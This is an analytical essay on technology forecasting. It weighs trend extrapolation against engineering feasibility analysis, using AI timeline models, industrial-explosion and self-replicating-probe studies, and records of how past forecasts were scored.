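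The same critic objected to averaging the anchors. If five factors in an estimate are each wrong by a factor of two, in random directions, their product will typically be wrong by a factor of less than five, because the errors partly cancel. But this requires every factor to be roughly right, and one very bad guess can ruin the result. The critic's example was the evolution anchor, in which nematode worms turned out to account for most of the computation. Alexander had already answered that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the median. This defends the median well but does little to defend the probabilities for very early or very late dates, which depend heavily on the extreme anchors.

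It is too early to conclude, as the critic did, that Yudkowsky was right and Cotra wrong. Transformative AI has not arrived, and Yudkowsky offered few numerical forecasts to score, apart from a half-serious bet at even odds on 2030.

The blogger Nostalgebraist had argued in 2022 that the Bio Anchors model looked complicated but depended on one or two assumptions. He thought the main one was that Moore's law would continue, and mentioned algorithmic progress almost as an aside. Moore's law turned out not to matter much, but he was right that the result depended on very few assumptions. If a yearly growth factor is set at 1.3 when it should be 3, the estimate is off by a factor of about 4,000 after ten years, and averaging more anchors doesn't reduce that error.

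Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, criticised the model for using single values for such rates instead of ranges. Cotra published alternative settings, but even her aggressive ones gave a median date of 2040 for transformative AI. Her main model gave it about an 8 percent chance of arriving by 2030.

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, defended a more modest use of the report in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for setting limits on when transformative AI would arrive. The generous upper anchors do help set a late limit, because they give a reason to expect it this century even if training is extremely inefficient. The method was much worse at setting an early limit, because nobody had allowed for algorithms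 improving so quickly.

A further objection appeared in Alexander's *Open Thread 422*. David Schneider-Joseph pointed out that Cotra had judged how far 2020's algorithms fell short of the brain partly by comparing human technology with nature, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. These comparisons would have given nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040. But the model counts algorithmic progress from 2020, so its starting point has to describe algorithms in that year. Even at Cotra's slow rate of 30 percent a year, algorithms would improve by a factor of 190 in twenty years. Alexander asked whether everyone had missed this, but did not claim to have settled it.

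### Testing the requirement

Epoch AI has built a version of the model that uses scaling laws instead of biology to put bounds on the computation required. Scaling laws describe how an AI model's errors shrink as developers train it with more computation. This bases the estimate more firmly on measurements of real AI models, but a forecaster still has to decide how small the errors must be before an AI model transforms the economy.

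METR's time horizon measures how long a task a finished model can complete, while Cotra's effective horizon is the experience a model needs for each piece of feedback in training. Alexander argues that METR's results rule out Cotra's anchor that requires only seconds, because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds and have not transformed the world. But that anchor describes training, and Cotra thought that a model trained on short-horizon problems might learn to carry out long ones. Developers have trained language models largely by having them predict the next word, and those models now complete tasks that take people hours. If anything, this is evidence for her short-horizon anchor.

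A better test of the computation requirement, and the only direct one, will come when developers either build transformative AI or pass the anchors' levels of computation without it. If algorithms tripled in efficiency every year from 2020 to 2025, Grok 4's training run, the largest known, was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. At 10.7-fold annual growth, training runs would pass 10³¹, the lower end of Cotra's brain-sized anchors, in about 2027, and 10³⁸, the upper end, in about 2034. If transformative AI arrived near the beginning of that period, the long-horizon anchor would have been far too high. If it had not arrived by the end, Cotra would have put too much weight on low requirements.

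## Forecasting technologies that automated research would build

Cotra's Bio Anchors report forecast when AI could transform the world, but did not cover what the AI would then build. Epoch AI quotes her as saying that superhuman AI systems would probably develop near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology a year or two into the process. Extrapolating existing trends can't settle whether she is right, because people did the research behind all those trends.

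### When the researchers change

Transistor density grew steadily because companies kept hiring more researchers as each one achieved less. Suppose AI systems suddenly multiplied the number of chip researchers by n, and the number then stayed fixed. If difficulty depends on the density already reached, as in the earlier calculation, the progress after t years, measured in years at the old rate, is

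ln(1 + 0.068nt) / 0.068

Ten times as many researchers would make 30 years of progress at the old rate in a decade, and a hundred times as many would make 62 years of progress. With a hundred times as many researchers, the forecast should therefore be far above the old trend line but far below one that is a hundred times steeper. Physical limits would stop progress before it reached 62 years' worth, because transistors would have to be much smaller than atoms. The formula also assumes that the new researchers all have enough equipment and don't duplicate each other's work.

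AI systems doing research might also think faster than people, which helps most when each step depends on the one before. In Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*, a recorded discussion, one speaker argues that adding people can't speed up progress without limit because ideas pass slowly between human brains. The economist Phil Trammell replies that language, writing and the internet have already shortened that delay. Copies of an AI system might shorten it much further, but forecasters can't work out by how much from records of human research.

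### Epoch AI's proposal

In July 2026 Epoch AI argued that forecasters had thought hard about how capable AI might become, but rarely about how hard particular technologies would be to develop. It proposed a three-step procedure:

1. Define one technology concretely, such as a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and launches the copies onwards.
2. State assumptions about the AI workers, including their number, speed and control over physical machinery. For example, each might match a remote human worker and need one H100 chip to run.
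3. Estimate how long these workers would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

Epoch AI disputes the objection that such forecasts already exist. It argues that most work on AI's effects predicts economic output, which reveals little about specific inventions. A forecast that world output will grow a hundredfold, for example, leaves open whether people will reach the stars. Engineers have written detailed roadmaps for nanotechnology and brain emulation, but without assumptions about AI workers. Epoch AI could think of only one public analysis of the kind it wanted, a study of energy production by Damon Binder of the funder Coefficient Giving.

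Critics also say that the future is too uncertain for such studies to be useful. Epoch AI responds by citing the successes of Tsiolkovsky and Clarke, which it admits it hand-picked. These examples are also weak support for the third step, because Tsiolkovsky's equation could not give a date, and Clarke's 1945 guess that relay satellites were perhaps half a century away was too pessimistic by about 30 years.

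The last objection is that people can't model a superintelligence, just as a chess beginner can't predict a grandmaster's moves. Epoch AI suggests first considering a billion AIs that only match top human experts. If they could build nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. This is a good reply, but it can't show that a technology is out of reach, because smarter AIs might succeed where expert-level ones would fail.

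### An economy that builds its own workers

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) starts with existing technology and assumes that AI can do all the work people do at a competitive cost, including operating robots. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. The economy could then manufacture its own workforce, and its growth would depend on how fast machines can make more machines.

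He estimates this from US government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. If the economy reinvested everything it made, physical output could double about once a year, or in under two years after allowing for construction delays. If it reinvested half, output would double every 20 months. These rates apply to an economy already dominated by heavy industry. Starting from today's economy, electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

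In *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, Binder allows the machines to use production methods that suit cheap labour, including some from as early as 1947, when factories used more workers and less equipment. This cuts the doubling time to between four and eight months. Energy is the tightest constraint in these calculations, so he then asks how quickly a better energy system could reproduce itself.

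### A power system that doubles in weeks

A solar panel adds to the energy supply only after it has generated as much energy as was used to make it. Today's large installations take about a year to do this, mostly because manufacturers build panels to survive outdoors for 25 years. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, Binder designs a system to last one year. Its panels are a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, which robots unroll on the ground and staple down. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light well.

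A square metre of film weighs about 100 grams and takes 4.1 megajoules to make. It delivers an average of 40 watts over the day and night, so it generates that much energy in 1.2 days. Recovering the energy used to make the rest of the system takes longer. The table gives the figures for a system that sends power 1,000 kilometres and uses iron-air batteries at night.

| Part | Energy to make it, per watt delivered | Days of output needed to repay it |
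|---|---|---|
| Panels | 0.15 megajoules | 1.8 |
| Cables, converters and power lines | 0.57 megajoules | 6.6 |
| Batteries | 0.17 megajoules | 2.0 |
| Total | 0.90 megajoules | 10.4 |

The factories take energy to build as well. When an economy grows quickly, most of its factories are new and have had little time to repay that energy. If λ is the fraction by which the system grows each day, Binder's estimates give

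10.4λ + 154λ² = 1

The first term is the energy that goes into the grid, and the second is the energy that goes into the factories. The solution is a growth rate of 5.4 percent a day, which doubles the system every 13 days. Delays in production and construction raise the doubling time to 16 days. With factories as heavy as today's but no delays, it would be 32 days.

The most important design choice is to use very little material. If every part of the grid took ten times as much energy to make, the same equation would give a doubling time of 81 days. Sending power farther also increases the time needed to recover the energy used in manufacturing, from 4.3 days for power used on the spot to 28 days for power sent 3,000 kilometres.

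Researchers have run the battery's catalyst for only hundreds of hours, so it may not last the assumed one year. Parts that failed after two months would slow growth only a little, because if the system doubles every 13 days, only about 4 percent of it is more than two months old. Such failures would be a serious problem once growth stopped.

Binder calculated the fastest growth that energy would allow, not how fast the whole economy would grow. He thinks robots and computer chips could be tighter constraints, because their supply chains are longer and harder to analyse. An AI model estimated the factories' size and construction time, so engineers should check those figures.

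Such growth couldn't last long either. Building about 100 terawatts of this design, a few doublings above the world's present power use, would exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium. Seawater contains more iodine, though, and other designs might not need caesium. Doubling every 13 days from the present level would cover all the Earth's land with panels in under four months.

Binder also allows for "decades of engineering advances" before anyone builds the system. He doesn't estimate how long AI workers would take to make those advances, so his analysis leaves out the part of Epoch AI's third step most relevant to Cotra's claim.

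### Probes to other galaxies

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) aimed to show that a civilisation able to travel between stars could also reach other galaxies, which makes the absence of visible aliens more puzzling.

Their probe carries a self-copying machine that weighs 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. They argue for this weight by comparison with an acorn, which weighs one gram and grows into a tree that makes more acorns. In the case that needs the most energy, the probe travels at 80 percent of the speed of light and uses a fusion rocket to stop. The rocket's exhaust moves at 8.4 percent of the speed of light, so the relativistic rocket equation gives a mass ratio of about 450,000. A 30-gram machine therefore needs a probe of nearly 14 tonnes, which they round up to 15.

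Sending two probes to each of 760 million galaxies takes 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules a second. If solar collectors around it captured a third of this and launchers passed half of that to the probes, the Sun would supply enough energy in six hours.

Mercury would supply the material for the collectors. An automated mine would start with one square kilometre of solar panels and send material into orbit, where machines would turn it into collectors that beamed back power for more mining. Even if each batch took five years to process and put in place, the machines would dismantle the whole planet in about 31 years, removing most of it in the last four.

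The 31-year estimate starts when a fully automated mine is already working on Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg assume AI and self-copying machines, and describe them only as plausible "over the next few millennia". Epoch AI cites the study as an argument that people could launch such a project within decades, which is true only if the decades are counted from when the mine is running. The study also doesn't work out the launchers in detail.

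The launch time depends heavily on the weight of the self-copying machine. A more conservative design from 1980 weighs 500 tonnes, which would raise the launch time from six hours to 11,400 years. Armstrong and Sandberg consider rocket efficiency and dust between galaxies their weakest assumptions. If the exhaust were 10 percent slower, the probe would have to be about four times as heavy. At 99 percent of the speed of light, their fastest speed, about 40 probes must be launched for one to reach the most distant galaxies. With ten times as much dangerous dust, the same formula gives hundreds of trillions of launches.

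A delay of 11,400 years hardly matters for their own question, because aliens could have had billions of years to reach us, but it matters a great deal for forecasting what AI could build within a few years of automating research.

### Growth models and fruit flies

Economists usually forecast the effects of automation without designing any machines. In the most relevant model, explained in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection*, doubling workers and equipment would double output even without new ideas, because people can set up a second copy of everything. But it also doubles the resources for research, and everyone can use the resulting ideas, so output more than doubles. Until now, nobody could manufacture more workers. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) consider whether using AI to remove that limit could make economic growth about ten times faster, and weigh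 nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks.

Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would be enough to greatly speed up growth, but automating research alone might not be. That result weakens the case for sudden inventions if AI systems become excellent researchers well before robots can do most physical work.

Davidson and Hadshar combine economic data with biology in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough note. They expect AI to first direct human workers, which might raise physical output tenfold. Robots would then build more robots. US manufacturers' buildings and equipment are worth about twice what manufacturers produce in a year, which suggests a doubling time of two years, or perhaps one year if AI improves management. Their final estimate for the first doublings is "a few years".

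They expect growth to accelerate as practice makes robots cheaper to build. In their data on other industries, costs typically halve after production doubles one to five times. They use animals to estimate an upper limit on the speed of growth. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so they think the number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks.

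Flies show that complex machines can copy themselves quickly, but a fly does not have to produce steel or send electricity across a continent. Binder makes the same point about algae, which can double in a couple of hours. His energy calculations are a better guide to the maximum speed, and they also show the danger of extending the cost trend alone. Forethought's most aggressive extrapolation has robots doubling in under a second, but Binder's solar-powered system would need about seven hours, even if every material took only the minimum energy that thermodynamics allows and there were no batteries or long power lines.

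The forecasts make very different assumptions about the slow physical parts of the work.

| Forecast | Experiments | Construction | Materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder, existing methods | No new research needed | Several months for a large factory | Enough minerals, but cheap oil runs short |
| Binder, minimal solar power | Decades of engineering already finished | Two to five weeks for a factory | Some known reserves run out after a few doublings |
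| Armstrong and Sandberg | AI and self-copying machines already exist | Five years to turn rock into working collectors | Mercury supplies nearly everything |
| Growth models | More workers and equipment produce more ideas | Machines and buildings often form a single total | Some models include scarce resources |
| Forethought | Costs fall with practice, but some research waits for new facilities | One to two years for a factory at first | Energy runs short before raw materials |

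### Whether physical trials set the pace

Sceptics can argue that laboratory work limits the gain from faster thinking, as it does in nanotechnology. Laboratory work is hardest to speed up when each design depends on the results of the last test. If a technology needs 40 prototypes in succession, and each takes three months to build and test, development takes at least ten years, however fast the engineers think and however many laboratories they have.

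Economic history offers some evidence that improving machines on a fixed set of tasks helps only until the remaining tasks limit output. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if US businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87 percent of their productivity growth up to 2023, even with machines improving at the same rate. Some industrial processes have also remained in use despite decades of research into alternatives. According to Binder, every attempt to replace the energy-intensive process for making titanium has failed.

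Supply chains add delays of their own. If machines produce new machines at a rate a, and each takes T years to come into use, the growth rate λ satisfies

λ = a × e^(−λT)

Suppose machines can produce their own value in new machines ten times a year. If new machines start producing immediately, the stock of machines doubles in 25 days. If they take a year to start, doubling takes almost five months, and making the machines ten times as productive only cuts this to two and a half months. Some delays are hard to remove, because concrete has to harden and chip factories take time to reduce their defect rates.

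Binder replies that rapid growth doesn't require experiments, since robots could copy existing factories. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could take it on, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. Construction can also be quick. *The AI industrial explosion part 1* notes that Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days. A commenter there doubted that the chip industry could expand so fast, even with unlimited money. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the necessary equipment and that a larger industry can make up for long lead times, but acknowledged he hadn't studied the problem in detail.

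His reply is convincing for mining, metals and ordinary factories, but less so for chips. It doesn't show that people would choose this kind of growth. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder wrote that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but reveals "very little about its likelihood".

The reply doesn't help Cotra's claim much either, because there is no nanotechnology factory to copy. Her timeline of a year or two would require AI systems to replace most physical trials with simulation or run many of them at once. A forecaster could start with the experiments at CBN Nano Technologies, list the steps that remain before a working assembler, and estimate how many must happen one after another.

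## Deciding how much weight each approach deserves

A forecaster who has both a trend line and a feasibility analysis must decide how far to trust each, and can start with how accurate each method has been in the past. Researchers have scored many old technology forecasts, but they have mostly compared trend extrapolation with expert opinion. An expert may give a number without doing any engineering calculation, so a poor result for experts is not necessarily evidence against speculative engineering.

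### Trends against expert opinion

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) offers the most direct comparison, covering six energy technologies whose future costs experts had already estimated. It extended cost trends from various past years, using Moore's law or Wright's law, and compared both kinds of forecast with actual costs in 2019. According to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the median trend forecast was closer for five of the six technologies. The trend forecasts' 90 percent ranges also contained the true cost much more often than the experts' ranges. For five of the six, the median forecasts were too high.

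If the two methods were equally good, trend extrapolation would still do better in at least five of six comparisons about 11 percent of the time. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because the same policies made several of these technologies cheaper at once, so the comparisons aren't fully independent. Also, none of the forecasts covered more than ten years.

The experts' narrow ranges are a common problem. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, report that experts are often seriously overconfident about future costs and performance. For example, *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, published by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, found that experts expected lower costs than those surveyed five years earlier, partly because costs had fallen so much in between.

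Computer models can produce the same error if their designers don't trust the trend. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections of how quickly the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected decline was 2.6 percent a year and none reached 6 percent, but costs actually fell by 15 percent a year. A system that cost a dollar in 2010 cost 20 cents by 2020, compared with the 77 cents implied by the average projection.

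Many of these models already used Wright's law, but their designers had added limits on how fast people could install solar panels and a floor below which costs could not fall. Actual costs repeatedly fell below these floors, and Way and colleagues know of no empirical evidence for them. No calculation from physics or materials supports such a floor either, although it looks like an engineering limit. However, the modellers did not intend their projections as forecasts, and solar power is an unusually favourable case for extrapolation. Way and colleagues note that the costs of most technologies have stayed roughly constant. Carbon capture, for example, has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use.

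Experts can still help when a technology is too new to have a trend. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method from Sievert and colleagues, who asked experts how complex a design was and how much each installation had to be customised. They used the answers to choose a learning rate from data on similar technologies. When they tested the method on onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, 83 to 100 percent of the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs. Wide ranges overlap easily, so the test is lenient, but it is sensible to rely on experts to describe the design and on past data for the rate of progress.

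### Dates are harder than possibilities

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested whether nine features of a forecast affected its accuracy. Only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Quantitative methods were more accurate. About 38 percent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14 percent of longer ones.

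Kott and Perconti (2018) reached a much more favorable result in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They extracted 81 predictions about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources written in the 1990s, including a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the predictions from 0 (false) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76.

The two studies defined success very differently. Fye and colleagues required the event to happen within 30 percent of the predicted waiting time, so a forecast made in 1980 for the year 2000 succeeded only if the event occurred between 1994 and 2006. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if, by 2020, any developed country had a fully tested prototype, used it even experimentally, or offered it for sale. Technologies that arrived early still counted, as did those no army had bought in quantity. Kott and Perconti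 were therefore testing something closer to possibility than timing. The gap between 14 and 76 percent is consistent with people judging possibility much better than timing, although the two studies also covered different subjects.

The military result probably makes the forecasters look more accurate than they were. Kott and Perconti left out vague predictions and did not count technologies that appeared but that no one in their sample had predicted. Some of the predictions were also modest, such as a drone that would carry a laser for marking targets. On the other hand, Kott and Perconti turned cautious statements into definite ones, which made them easier to get wrong, and the list contained contradictions. One source predicted that a combat aircraft would carry a laser able to destroy other aircraft, and another predicted that no ground or air vehicle would carry laser weapons, so at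 least one had to be wrong.

Predictions about sensing, computing and communication averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Kott and Perconti cite a similar finding by Richard Albright, who reviewed forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80 percent of the computing and communication forecasts were right, compared with less than half in other fields. Albright suggested that steady improvements in computing were already visible in 1967. This supports trusting a long trend where one exists, but neither study checked whether the forecasters had used one.

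Specialist knowledge helps with some long-range questions and not others. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes in national borders. One possible reason is that a nuclear programme must go through years of technical stages that a specialist can follow.

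### Why the records are hard to score

Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy looked for past forecasts that could show whether forecasting ten or more years ahead is practical, but found that he could learn little from them. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) gives an example from 1964: "Reliable weather forecasts will be in use between 1972 and 1988." Nobody can score this without deciding what counts as reliable. A 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 is much easier to check against the true number, which was about 6.1 billion.

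The population forecast is easy to score because it names a quantity people were already measuring. Trend forecasts usually name such a quantity, but claims about new machines often don't, so studies that exclude vague forecasts probably exclude more speculative engineering than extrapolation. Muehlhauser also points out that forecasters seldom say how confident they are, and that reviewers seldom know how hard the questions were. A 60 percent success rate is impressive for forecasts of surprising inventions but poor for forecasts about things already on sale. Fye and colleagues compared the forecasts they studied with random guesses, but Muehlhauser doesn't find their model of random guessing convincing.

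Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, tried a simpler test. He asked the consultancy Arb Research to score technology predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose these writers because they had thought seriously about the future and were not famous merely for having been right. He concluded that their record was respectable.

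The scores depend a lot on the judge. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that people would have space travel "not fifty years from now, but much sooner". Arb marked this as wrong, and a reader understandably objected, since Gagarin flew 12 years later. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had an AI model score ten of Asimov's predictions on Arb's scale, which gives two points for a clear success, one for a near miss and none for a failure. The model gave the same score as Arb for only seven of them. If the other three all moved one point in the same direction, Asimov's total would change by 15 percentage points.

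Supporters of Ray Kurzweil have credited him with 86 percent accuracy, but a stricter check of the list they cited found only 7 percent. Other well-known futurists whose predictions were precise enough to score got 10 percent at most. Kurzweil often went wrong by assuming exponential growth in fields where the data didn't show it. In 2001, for example, he predicted that within a decade life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. The measured trend in life expectancy didn't imply this, so trend extrapolation isn't entirely to blame for the error.

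Hardly anyone has tested speculative engineering as a method. One of Kott and Perconti's sources, a book by Michael O'Hanlon, is fairly close to speculative engineering because he examined the science behind each technology himself. The book supplied 33 of their predictions, but Kott and Perconti chose not to compare the forecasters. *Futurism's Track Record* offers the impression that futurists who respect known physics judge feasibility much better than educated opinion does, but are often too optimistic about dates. The cases of Tsiolkovsky and Drexler fit this, but the essay states that it isn't based on a systematic survey.

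A proper test would start with every feasibility analysis in some archive, such as an engineering journal from the 1960s, not just the famous ones. Reviewers would check which designs engineers later built, which assumptions proved wrong and which designs nobody tried. The last group would be large, and its designs would count as neither successes nor failures.

### Forecasts of AI

Several AI forecasts are now old enough to score. People who expected slower growth than the trend implied have often been wrong, including the superforecasters on training costs, Cotra on algorithmic progress, and Ge and colleagues with their simple S-curve.

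People who expected a sudden acceleration were wrong too, though by less. By the end of 2025, the *AI 2027* curve for the 80 percent time horizon was two and a half doublings too high. At one doubling every four months, that made it about ten months early. People who argued that reinforcement learning would cause a jump were about six months early.

Simple extrapolation did better, but only when fitted to the right period. METR's January 2026 trend for models released since 2024, projected forward, came close to the work-week time horizon reported later that year, while its trend since 2019 fell far short. Choosing the shorter period after seeing the result would make the comparison unfair, but a forecaster in January could have justified it independently, because developers had begun in late 2024 to train models to reason step by step.

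These cases suggest that knowledge of the mechanism is more useful for choosing which data to extend than for adjusting the slope by judgement. But the cases are few and not a random sample. They also come from a period in which AI progress did not stall, and a sample that included a stall would make the sceptics look better.

### Six questions

With so little direct evidence about speculative engineering, a forecaster has to judge from the details of the question.

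1. Is the question about possibility or about a date? A feasibility analysis deserves most of the weight on possibility, because a rising line can pass straight through a physical limit. For a date, the trend deserves most of the weight, and the engineer's main job is to supply the requirement. The contrast between the two scoring studies supports this division.

2. Is there a long series on the quantity that matters? If so, the trend deserves a lot of weight for forecasts no longer than the record itself. Beyond that, small mistakes in the slope dominate the error. If the series measures only a substitute, such as test scores in place of useful work, the forecaster should widen the range. With no series at all, the best option is to borrow a rate from similar technologies, as Sievert and colleagues did.

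3. Are the inputs stable? A trend that depends on growing budgets deserves less weight once those budgets approach what investors can afford. It also deserves less if AI systems replace the researchers who produced it. In both cases the forecaster can still use the old data to estimate how much progress each unit of effort brought, and then forecast the effort separately.

4. How much headroom is left? If the requirement would use only a small part of it, the limit hardly affects the forecast and the trend should keep its weight. If the requirement is close to the limit, engineering should take over. The forecaster must check whether the limit comes from physics or from one design, since engineers can change designs.

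5. Is there a threshold mechanism? When nothing useful happens below some critical level, as in a nuclear chain reaction, the trend in useful output is almost worthless. Engineering deserves more weight, provided that someone has measurements that locate the threshold. An analogy with nuclear weapons is not enough. The forecaster can then extrapolate whatever is approaching the threshold, as Fermi did with neutrons.

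6. Have people demonstrated all the components? If every part works, and the parts work together, there is little left to argue about on possibility, and the useful evidence is about cost and speed. If one essential part exists only on paper, the whole design is no more likely to work than that part. More data on the other parts won't change this.

The answers often favour different approaches. Fusion has a long data series for the triple product, which favours extrapolation, but each large step needs a much more expensive machine, which favours engineering and economics. It makes more sense to combine the two approaches in one calculation than to average their results, because an engineer who gives a design a 70 percent chance of working has not given a date that can be averaged with the extrapolated one.

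### A worked example

Suppose, in an invented case, that machines for reading proteins double in speed every year. An engineer calculates that a cheap blood test for many diseases would become practical with machines 64 times as fast as today's. That requires six more doublings. Each year there is a 5 percent chance that the trend will break, and a 70 percent chance that the engineer's requirement is right. Treat any break as fatal to the schedule. If the two risks are independent, the chance that the test arrives within six years is

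(1 − 0.05)⁶ × 0.7 = 0.735 × 0.7 = 0.51

or about 51 percent. The table changes one input at a time.

| Doublings needed | Yearly chance of a break | Chance the requirement is right | Chance of arrival on schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5% | 70% | 51% |
| 3 | 5% | 70% | 60% |
| 12 | 5% | 70% | 38% |
| 6 | 2% | 70% | 62% |
| 6 | 10% | 70% | 37% |
| 6 | 5% | 50% | 37% |
| 6 | 5% | 90% | 66% |

The calculation can also help the forecaster decide what to investigate. With three doublings to go, removing all doubt about the requirement would raise the chance from 60 to 86 percent, while removing all risk of a break in the trend would raise it only to 70. With twelve to go, removing the doubt would raise the chance from 38 to 54 percent, and removing the risk would again raise it to 70. The two matter equally at about seven doublings. The forecaster should spend more time with the engineers if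 fewer than seven remain, and more time studying what keeps the trend going if more remain.

The 5 percent needs a justification. By Lindy's law, a trend that has lasted 17 years has a 17/23, or 74 percent, chance of lasting another six, which is almost exactly the figure used here. If the trend were only seven years old, the chance would be 54 percent and the final answer would fall to 38 percent. Someone who knows why the trend has lasted can make a better estimate than this rule gives, but should say what they know.

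Even when a trend holds, doublings are about as likely to come late as early. The chance that the test arrives by the end of the sixth year is therefore closer to half of 51 percent, or 26 percent. In the other half of the cases where the trend holds, the test arrives somewhat later. It is safer to read the 51 percent as the chance that the test arrives at roughly the time the trend predicts.

A technology can still arrive late if a requirement fails. Suppose that if 64 times today's speed is too little, 256 times will be enough. Reaching 256 times takes two more doublings, or eight years in all, and the trend has a 66 percent chance of lasting that long. If we again ignore noise, the chance of arrival within eight years is 0.7 × 0.735 + 0.3 × 0.663, or 71 percent. Likewise, a break that halves the rate of progress delays the test by at most six years. The chance of arrival on schedule stays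 at 51 percent, but the chance of arrival within twelve years rises to about 70 percent, even if no speed above 64 times helps.

### Dependence and double counting

Multiplying the two chances is correct only if they are independent. If we know only that the trend has a 73.5 percent chance of lasting and the requirement has a 70 percent chance of being right, the chance of both could be anywhere from 43.5 to 70 percent.

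The trend may be more likely to last if the engineer is right, because promising early results will keep investors paying for faster machines. Suppose the trend's yearly chance of breaking is 3 percent if the engineer is right and about 11 percent if the engineer is wrong. The trend's overall chance of lasting six years is unchanged, but the chance of success rises to 0.97⁶ × 0.7, or 58 percent.

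The link can also run the other way. Manufacturers may be able to keep increasing the speed only by accepting more reading errors. The machines would then have to read each protein more times, and a 64-fold speedup would no longer be enough. In that case, the trend is more likely to continue when the requirement is wrong. If the yearly chance that the trend breaks is 7 percent when the requirement is right and 1 percent when it is wrong, the chance of success falls to 45 percent.

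Double counting is easier to miss. If the engineer's 30 percent doubt includes 10 percentage points for the possibility that machines will stop getting faster, that possibility is counted twice, because the 5 percent yearly risk already covers it. Removing those 10 points raises the engineer's confidence in the requirement from 70 to 80 percent and the final answer to 59 percent.

The mistake can also make a forecast too optimistic. Suppose a second engineer also gives the requirement a 70 percent chance, and both engineers started from even odds. Each engineer's evidence then favours the requirement by 7 to 3. If the evidence is independent, together it favours the requirement by 49 to 9, which raises the requirement's chance to 84 percent and the final answer from 51 to 62 percent. But if both engineers relied on the same laboratory measurement, the second opinion adds no evidence, and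 the final answer should stay at 51 percent.

Someone also has to turn fast machines into a test that doctors can buy. If there is an 80 percent chance that a company does this on time, given that the machines are fast enough, the overall chance falls to 41 percent. Adding factors is reasonable when each one represents a real obstacle, but a critic who adds ten small obstacles, each with a 90 percent chance of being overcome, can bring almost any forecast below 35 percent. Forecasters have to estimate each chance as if the earlier steps had already succeeded, because success at one step often makes the next more likely.

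### Signs of misuse

Some signs suggest that a forecaster is using trend extrapolation badly:

- The start of the data gives the steepest or the flattest possible line, and the forecaster doesn't show the alternatives.
- The metric appeared only after the event that it supposedly predicted.
- Nobody says what value the line has to reach before the technology works.
- The line runs much further into the future than the data run into the past, but the error range doesn't widen to match.
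- The rate of progress comes from solar panels or transistors, with no reason to think that the new technology will behave like them instead of like carbon capture.
- An assumed acceleration appears on the same graph as the measurements, so that it looks like part of the data.

Feasibility analyses have their own:

- The design has no cost estimate, or the estimate leaves out the factories.
- A date appears without any data on how long similar projects took.
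- The design has generous safety margins everywhere except in the part that nobody has tested.
- The analyst answers each objection by switching to another design, without checking that the new one still meets the other requirements.
- A critic finds a flaw in one design and announces that the goal is impossible.
- A limit on cost or performance has no calculation behind it, like the floors under solar prices.

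With either method, it is a bad sign if nobody plans to check the forecast. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody involved in even the most prominent long-range forecasting studies he had seen went back to score the forecasts. The forecaster in the protein example could avoid this by publishing the 51 percent with its two parts. If machine speeds were still doubling after three years, the chance that the trend would last the remaining three would rise to 86 percent. If the forecast later failed, readers could see which part had been wrong.
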